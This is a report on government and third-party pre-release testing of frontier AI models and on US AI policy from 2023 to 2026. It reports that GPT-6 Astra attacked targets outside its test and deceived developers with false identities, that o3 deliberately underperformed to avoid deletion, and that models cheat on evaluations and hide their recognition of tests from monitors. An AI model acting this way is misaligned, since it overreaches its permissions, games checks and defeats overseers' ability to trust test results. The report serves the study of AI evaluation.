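If ability equals difficulty, the model has a one-half probability of solving the task, and that probability rises with the model's ability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the passes and failures, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 solves half.

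By this measure DeepSeek V4 was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the two estimates. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% on PortBench, against 78%. It may have learned material close to the public tests, or it may be weaker at long programming jobs, and the scores alone can't settle which.

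CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, to guard against choosing tests that favour American models. It has also published findings that favour DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although an earlier CAISI evaluation had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost, performance and security. Bias is harder to rule out for PortBench, because the test is private and outsiders can't rerun it. CAISI also estimated V4's cyber score from only a sample of the tasks.

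The eight-month figure also depends on which fields CAISI includes. The AI Security Institute, which tested only cyber skills, found DeepSeek V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. CAISI had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

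The joint test of a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, came closest to a test before release. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could in principle still have withheld the weights. The evaluators switched off system-level safeguards on the American comparison models to measure those models' full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

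K3 did much worse than the best American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the average understates the importance of that success, because an attacker with the same one-in-ten chance on each try would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

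### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the AI Security Institute's pre-release findings in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The institute had built a new test around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that others rely on. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models generating the responses from tools and websites.

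When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented false identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. When the testers ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500, but this safeguard depends on users remembering to give a clear instruction. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

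Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be a simulation, so the institute could not be sure the model would behave the same way on a real network. In the institute's other main behaviour test, Astra worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without prompting.

The institute also examined whether overseers could still learn much from reading Astra's reasoning. It gave models competition mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it could solve half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48%. A model that needs to write less and can control what it writes could hide more from a monitor, but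 the institute did not test whether Astra does so. It could not complete the tests of monitoring during long tasks with tools, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

### Time, reporting and publication

Evaluators repeatedly complain about short deadlines but seldom publish exact figures. The two institutes describe their access in 2024 only as a "limited period". Apollo Research, a private evaluator that also tested Astra before release, had three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider low rates of bad behaviour strong evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model often suspected a test. The Kimi K3 assessment was published within a week of the model's launch, but the testers ran only some of their cyber tests.

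The developer gets the results first. In 2024 both institutes gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before the models were released, so the companies could act on them. Both companies also patched the vulnerabilities CAISI found while working with them. The AI Security Institute published an account of its security work with the two companies in September 2025.

The public receives the results later and in less detail. The American and British institutes published their Claude results four weeks after the model's release and their o1 results 13 days after. OpenAI included the main British findings on Astra in its own document on launch day. The British institute published its own article on 28 September, adding that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had. CAISI has published detailed results for only some of its evaluations.

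## How much do the results of such tests prove?

Tests can give strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but only weaker evidence that it is safe. If a model breaks into a practice network, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with those prompts, tools and computing budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much and perhaps a good deal more.

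Even a success needs checking, because the model may have cheated. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests, the rate of cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff check for cheating by reading the records of runs and using an AI monitor. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Asking the model cannot replace these checks, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

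A model's cheating can make a test result almost unusable. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task could be, in hours of human work, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to complete it half the time. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the result was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

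### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of solving a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. It will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, notes that this is roughly 3/n when n is large. An attacker who can keep trying cares instead about the chance of at least one success in n attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The last column of the table gives this chance for a task that the model solves 5% of the time.

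| Attempts | Highest success rate compatible with no successes | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 50 | 6% | 92% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |

If a model solves a task one time in twenty, a team that stops after ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes fifty attempts with the same model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. This difference matters most when the attacker loses little by failing, as when someone tests an attack program on their own computer. It matters less if each failed attempt uses up rare materials or alerts the victim.

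Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model fails because the testers set up a tool wrongly, it will probably fail another ninety times for the same reason, and the 3% figure will apply only to the faulty set-up. A hundred attempts at one task also reveal little about how the model would do on other tasks. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, therefore bases its margins of error on the number of tasks rather than attempts.

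Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally able and completed nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, provided better evidence of improvement. The first version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

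A reported success rate of 0% can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined some of the zeros that developers had reported, and found that the tests in Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty of the challenge. If a developer reports 0% without giving the number of attempts or the rounding rule, readers can't be sure that the model never succeeded.

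### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what it can do. Its best-measured cause is a limited computing budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

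Testers can miss some abilities if they stop a run too early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Such runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford one, but a testing team needs several runs of each of many tasks, so its costs grow much faster.

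The institute addresses this by testing at several budgets and checking whether the score has stopped rising. This works well on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. It works less well for cyberattacks. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the institute could report what it had achieved but not where it would have levelled off. Success rates in these tests rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

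Filters can also spoil a measurement. In June 2026, some outside testers of Claude Fable 5 risked unknowingly scoring a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. Government testers can avoid most of this problem by getting a version without filters. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that even a version with safeguards removed sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

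### Short access and later changes

A short testing period rules out the slowest methods first, such as uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that such studies are strong evidence about real risk but hard to fit in before a release. He also argues that CAISI, METR and other outside evaluators have too little time and access to test frontier models rigorously. UK AISI worries that faster releases will leave too little time to check results for cheating.

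Developers can give testers more time by sharing an unfinished version of a model, but the final version may be stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners. Testers who start early therefore need to repeat at least their most important tests on the final version.

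After a model's release, users add tools and, if they have the weights, train it further. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) warns that outsiders with better software or more computing power can get more from a model than its developer did. Giving the model more attempts during the original test doesn't solve this problem. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a model's success rate over many attempts neither predicts nor limits what it could do after more training.

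Before release, evaluators can test a model with the tools people are likely to give it and with some retraining, and they can test it again afterward. Retesting helps least with open-weight models because nobody can recall them, so evaluators need to be most thorough in drawing out those models' capabilities before release.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. Only six of the tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber set would take an expert more than eight hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by UK AISI, reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the best models succeed too often for the institute to calculate how long a task they can manage.

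A perfect score still proves that a model can do the tasks, but testers can't tell whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated.

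The obvious remedy is a harder test, and the institute is building networks with active defenders, but models can soon solve harder tests too. A model completed Cooling Tower soon after the institute had reported it unsolved, and by December 2026 two models had solved the institute's hardest network. Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate, because someone has to find experts and time them doing the tasks. The institute has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

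### From a test task to real harm

The errors described so far mostly make a model look weaker than it is. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because they differ from the real world. For example, The Last Ones has no defenders, so UK AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The gap between test scores and practical ability is wider in biology. The AI Security Institute reports that frontier models have far surpassed its expert baseline of 38% on biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test that asks models to design DNA fragments, because a good score may not mean that the design would work.

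Testing with people is closer to real conditions, but its results are harder to interpret. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a weapon. Two compared its help to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero out of four. Across the chemical and biological exercises, reviewers found that the model made serious numerical errors and sounded too confident, and that users who knew enough to challenge it caught more mistakes. A novice might therefore gain less than the model's test scores suggest. A large uplift study could measure this, but it takes time and can't safely include the final steps of making a weapon.

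### Models that recognise a test

A test may also mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors.

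Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. O'Brien cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Evaluators who rely on the model's written reasoning could therefore miss most cases.

Models that recognise a test do not necessarily change their behaviour because of it, but there is at least one clear example of a model doing so. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. According to O'Brien, the model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. Because the researchers had planted the note, the experiment shows that a model can deliberately underperform, but not that this is common in government tests.

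Evidence from ordinary testing is more reassuring. Anthropic checked 800 records from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5.1 and found no sign of underperformance that would have affected the results, though it described the check as lightweight. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

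When a model recognises that it is being tested, tests of its behaviour become less reliable than tests of its ability. A model that writes a working attack has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But good conduct in an obvious test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere, and bad conduct may be equally misleading if the model treats the setting as harmless fiction. For this reason, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of behaviour tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025, explaining that it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

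Evaluators respond by making tests more realistic and by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. Li and colleagues' method helps them find the tests that models most easily recognise as tests. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internals, it found cases in which the model appeared to register a test without saying so, including some in which it then took a forbidden action. Such methods can expose a problem, but nobody can yet use them to certify that a model has hidden nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that this uncertainty does not prove that a hidden ability exists.

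### The false-assurance objection

Critics argue that official testing may make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Londoño (2026) makes a version of this argument in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He objects that outsiders cannot judge whether a secret process has competent testers and sound criteria. He also asks whether a company could still be held liable for a false safety claim that had received the government's "green light".

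Suppose, as an invented example, that officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test would detect the ability 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. The result is useful, but a company that treated 9% as zero and removed its safeguards could leave the public worse off than if nobody had run the test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, so an official who declares a model safe because a test found nothing is overstating the result.

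Supporters of testing can reply that a government doesn't have to declare a model safe. A successful attack in a test is a good reason to restrict access or warn defenders, and an unclear result can also be a reason for caution. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it would and added filters and access controls. When tests are used this way, understating a model's ability does much less harm. But filters also block legitimate work, as Anthropic admits its cyber filters do.

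This reply addresses the objection to testing but not the one to secrecy. If officials publish neither their methods nor their results, outsiders can't tell a demanding test from a perfunctory one, and may take testing itself as approval. Londoño accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified. Officials could still publish their criteria and the limits of their tests. They should also disclose any control the developer has over publication, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, and METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

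### What a careful report can conclude

A careful report could say that a particular version of a model failed to complete an attack in ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each. It could add that ten failures would be unlikely if the model's success rate under those conditions were above 26%. The result would not prove that the model is unable to carry out the attack, or that an attacker with better tools would fail.

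Getting past a safeguard proves that it can fail, but a failed attempt shows only that the safeguard withstood the testers' methods for the time they had. Testers can rank two models if both had the same tasks, tools and budget, and if the difference in results is too large to be easily explained by luck.

Readers also need to know whether the safeguards were on, whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, and how the testers handled cheating by the model. A pass rate alone can hide important differences in how models go about a task. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

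## What did Washington do from 2023 to early 2026?

Federal policy on frontier models began in July 2023, when seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. One commitment was to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release. The companies chose their own testers and faced no set penalty for skipping a test.

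Biden went further on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order's requirements for developers were fairly modest, though his successor later made it a symbol of overregulation.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden announced a policy of testing AI systems for risks "before they are put to use". He placed a narrower legal duty on companies, directing the Commerce Secretary to require them to report to the government.

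The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

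Developers had to tell officials about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report red-team test results. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests, and until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

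A company that had not run such tests had no results to send, and the reporting rule didn't require it to give officials access to the model.

The order also had to define which models it covered. Nobody can be sure what a model can do before training it, so Biden used the amount of computing power used in training as a stopgap until the Commerce Department settled on technical conditions. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which by most outside estimates was more than any released model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

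Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. One test was whether the machines in a single data centre could, in theory, perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but officials would still have learned from the reports who could train a reportable model within a month or two.

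Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a developer with efficient methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model could exceed it.

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defence. It was an unusual basis for requiring reports on software tests. The reporting requirement was also easy to remove, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing another. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when Biden left office.

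The order did not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. But Biden asked the Homeland Security Secretary to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make weapons, including possible "requirements for safety evaluations". Critics therefore had some reason to fear that reporting would lead to regulation, but much less reason to say that the order was already holding the industry back.

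### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

Government testing developed separately from the reporting duty. After Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

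The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service notes that they also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

Biden strengthened the institute's position in government on 24 October 2024 with the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). The memorandum made the institute the main point of contact for developers and directed the Commerce Department to build a lasting ability to test frontier models before release. Testing was to be voluntary, even though Biden's order from the year before had made reporting compulsory. The institute was to examine cyber, biological and chemical risks and a model's ability to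 act autonomously. Where appropriate, testers were also to consider harm to civil rights and liberties, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would run classified tests.

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the institute, followed on 20 November. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to design new tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

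By the end of 2024, companies therefore had a legal duty to report, and two of them had also agreed to let officials test their models. The reporting duty was the first of these arrangements to end.

### Trump's reversal

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 the same day through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The replacement refers to Biden's order as already revoked, though people often credit the replacement with the rescission, as Trump did in a later order.

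Executive Order 14179 required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute or its agreements, so staff and companies had to wait for the review to learn whether the institute would stay open.

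Vice President JD Vance made the change of tone clear at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," he said, according to CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025). He had come to talk about opportunity, and his priorities were American dominance, light regulation, AI free of ideological bias, and growth that benefited workers. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI.

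The Washington Times (2025) quoted another line from the speech, that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Vance also said, in a remark that received less attention, that safety concerns did not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He announced no decision for or against government testing.

Amit Elazari, who runs a policy intelligence company and attended the summit, told CyberScoop that the administration still had a role for security protections where they served its wider aims, such as keeping competitors from stealing American technology. The plans Lutnick announced for the institute four months later largely matched her assessment.

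### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

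Lutnick gave no example of the institute censoring or regulating anyone, and it had no power to regulate. His instructions to CAISI are better evidence of his intentions than his attack on the old institute. He told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of American models and remain part of NIST, all of which continued the institute's earlier work. The new tasks were to compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in rivals' models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

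The table compares Biden's October 2024 memorandum with Lutnick's instructions and the administration's July 2025 action plan.

| | Biden's memorandum | Lutnick's instructions | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous behaviour | Yes | Not named | Not named in the evaluation section |
| Civil rights and liberties | Yes, where appropriate | Not named | Not named in the evaluation section |
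| Flaws and influence in rivals' models | Not in the testing section | Yes | Yes |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | "In partnership with" developers |
| When to test | Before and after release | Not stated | Not stated |

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Since these were only examples, CAISI could still study whether a model might escape human control, but an official with a small budget would have had good reason to put that work last.

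Lutnick and the action plan both supported testing frontier models, but neither specified that it should happen before release. The policy of testing before release continued through the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Observers disagreed about the change from the start. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name, and took this as a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) wrote the day after the announcement that the administration had confirmed its commitment to standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. In a second article a month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Both writers could be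 right, since MacKenzie was describing the staff's work and Carvao was describing its purpose.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump ordered in January came out on 23 July 2025. Much of it is about removing rules and building data centres. It praises the rescission of Executive Order 14110, which it says "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also recommends that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risks.

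*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national-security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI lead tests of frontier models for these risks, working with the developers and with agencies that have the right expertise. It also recommends hiring leading AI researchers into government and keeping the tests up to date.

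The section's argument for testing suits an administration intent on winning the AI race. Because American companies are ahead, the risks in their models today are likely to appear in rivals' models soon. An official could therefore want to test an American model thoroughly without suspecting its developer of wrongdoing. By the same reasoning, the tests are useful even if they never delay a release.

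In the *Noteworthy* (2025) commentary on the plan from CNAS, a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers wrote that it was at first unclear whether CAISI would survive the new administration. He hoped the plan would help CAISI recruit and work with industry "with renewed confidence". Bullock (2025) also welcomed the evaluation section in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan made recommendations and placed no duty on any developer.

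The administration kept some of the concerns usually associated with AI safety. The plan also recommended that CAISI and two research agencies give priority to making AI systems understandable, resistant to attack and controllable. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that January, explains that the last goal means keeping AI systems under human control. Evading human control was one of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model. Under Trump it remained a subject for research, although Lutnick had not listed it among the risks CAISI should test for.

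The same paper, prepared for a congressional hearing on 14 January 2026, states that CAISI "tests and evaluates the most advanced American and foreign AI models". This public document showed that the administration was still testing models before the events of that spring.

Congress had still not passed a law establishing the centre. In 2024 the committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorised a similar body, and the action plan's support for evaluations was consistent with that bill. Without such a law, CAISI's existence and instructions depended largely on the Commerce Secretary, as Lutnick had just shown by changing its name and tasks in one announcement.

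### State laws and government purchases

Trump's next major order on AI targeted state laws. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it he said he had revoked his "predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He wanted a single national standard, made with Congress, that would override conflicting state laws. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* (2025) reports that this standard was to protect children and copyright and keep communities safe.

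The order could not repeal state laws (Taft, *Executive Order 14365*). It told federal agencies to challenge some of them and attach conditions to federal funding. It also set up an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the challenges (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026).

This affected frontier models indirectly. After Biden's reporting duty ended, most of developers' remaining legal duties to tell a government about dangerous models came from state laws such as California's SB 53. If the administration had overturned such laws before Congress passed a national standard, developers would have had fewer legal duties than in 2024, with only voluntary testing in their place. A uniform standard would help companies that would otherwise face 50 sets of rules, but the order left open what that standard would require of frontier developers.

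In March 2026, the administration gave Congress more detail in its National Policy Framework for AI. For frontier models, the framework recommended that Congress "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such plans could include testing, but the recommendation would not require it.

CAISI also signed an agreement that month with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Unlike CAISI, federal buyers can influence developers by refusing to buy a model that performs badly. Trump had already used this influence for a different purpose in July 2025, when he told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. House Science Committee staff noted that developers could help show compliance by releasing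 their evaluations. But purchasing rules apply only to companies that want government business, and buyers usually examine products that are already on sale.

### Did the administration drop testing, or change its purpose?

By one account, Trump abandoned government testing in January 2025 and returned to it in the spring of 2026. Some evidence supports this. He cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day, Vance dismissed safety concerns in Paris, and Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. NIST announced no testing agreements with developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI until May 2026. CAISI's most detailed public evaluations in this period were of Chinese models that anyone could download.

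Rescinding Biden's order did not end the tests, because the order was never the basis for them. The government lost information when compulsory reporting ended, but officials had been testing models under voluntary agreements, which remained in place. When NIST announced the new agreements in May 2026, it said that the earlier ones had been "renegotiated" to fit Lutnick's instructions and the action plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. TRAINS, which helped with testing, had also grown to include participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, which is further evidence that the government had not dropped testing.

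The other account is that the administration kept the tests but changed their purpose from safety to security. The Congressional Research Service describes this as an "apparent shift", giving alignment with human values as an example of AI safety and protection from cyberattacks as an example of AI security. The comparison of official instructions supports this view. Civil rights was removed from the list of things to test for, autonomous behaviour was no longer listed alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and competition with China became an explicit reason to evaluate models.

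But much of what the institute did under Biden would have fitted Lutnick's instructions. Two of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model were weapons and cyberattacks. He put the institute's testing role in a national security memorandum, and the institute set up a taskforce with "national security" in its name. The joint American and British tests of 2024 included biology and cyber skills, with help from the NSA.

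The change in federal policy is better described as continued testing for a narrower purpose, combined with the end of developers' duty to report. Under Biden, a frontier developer that refused to let officials test its model still had to tell them that it was training one and what its own tests had found. From January 2025 there was no general rule requiring this, so federal officials depended much more on companies' willingness to cooperate. This mattered most for developers that had signed no agreement, which until May 2026 included Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

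It is harder to tell whether testing slowed in early 2025, while the White House reviewed Biden's programmes and CAISI's future was in doubt, because NIST gives only an undated total. A dated list of evaluations, even without the models' names, would show whether testing continued through those months or stopped and restarted.

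## Why did the Trump administration turn to pre-release testing in spring 2026?

At the start of April 2026, CAISI had announced testing agreements with only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2 June it had agreements with five, and President Trump had signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models early. Officials' public explanations for the change were mostly about hacking, and the model they named was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

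### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the computer. It found nearly all of the flaws without human help.

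Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful, but the maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux patched the flaws it reported, and UK AISI also found in its tests that the model was unusually good at hacking.

Anthropic had already been discussing the model with US officials, who took it seriously. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. "This new Anthropic model is very powerful," Bessent said afterwards (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). On 17 April the Associated Press (2026) reported that White House chief of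 staff Susie Wiles planned to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the model.

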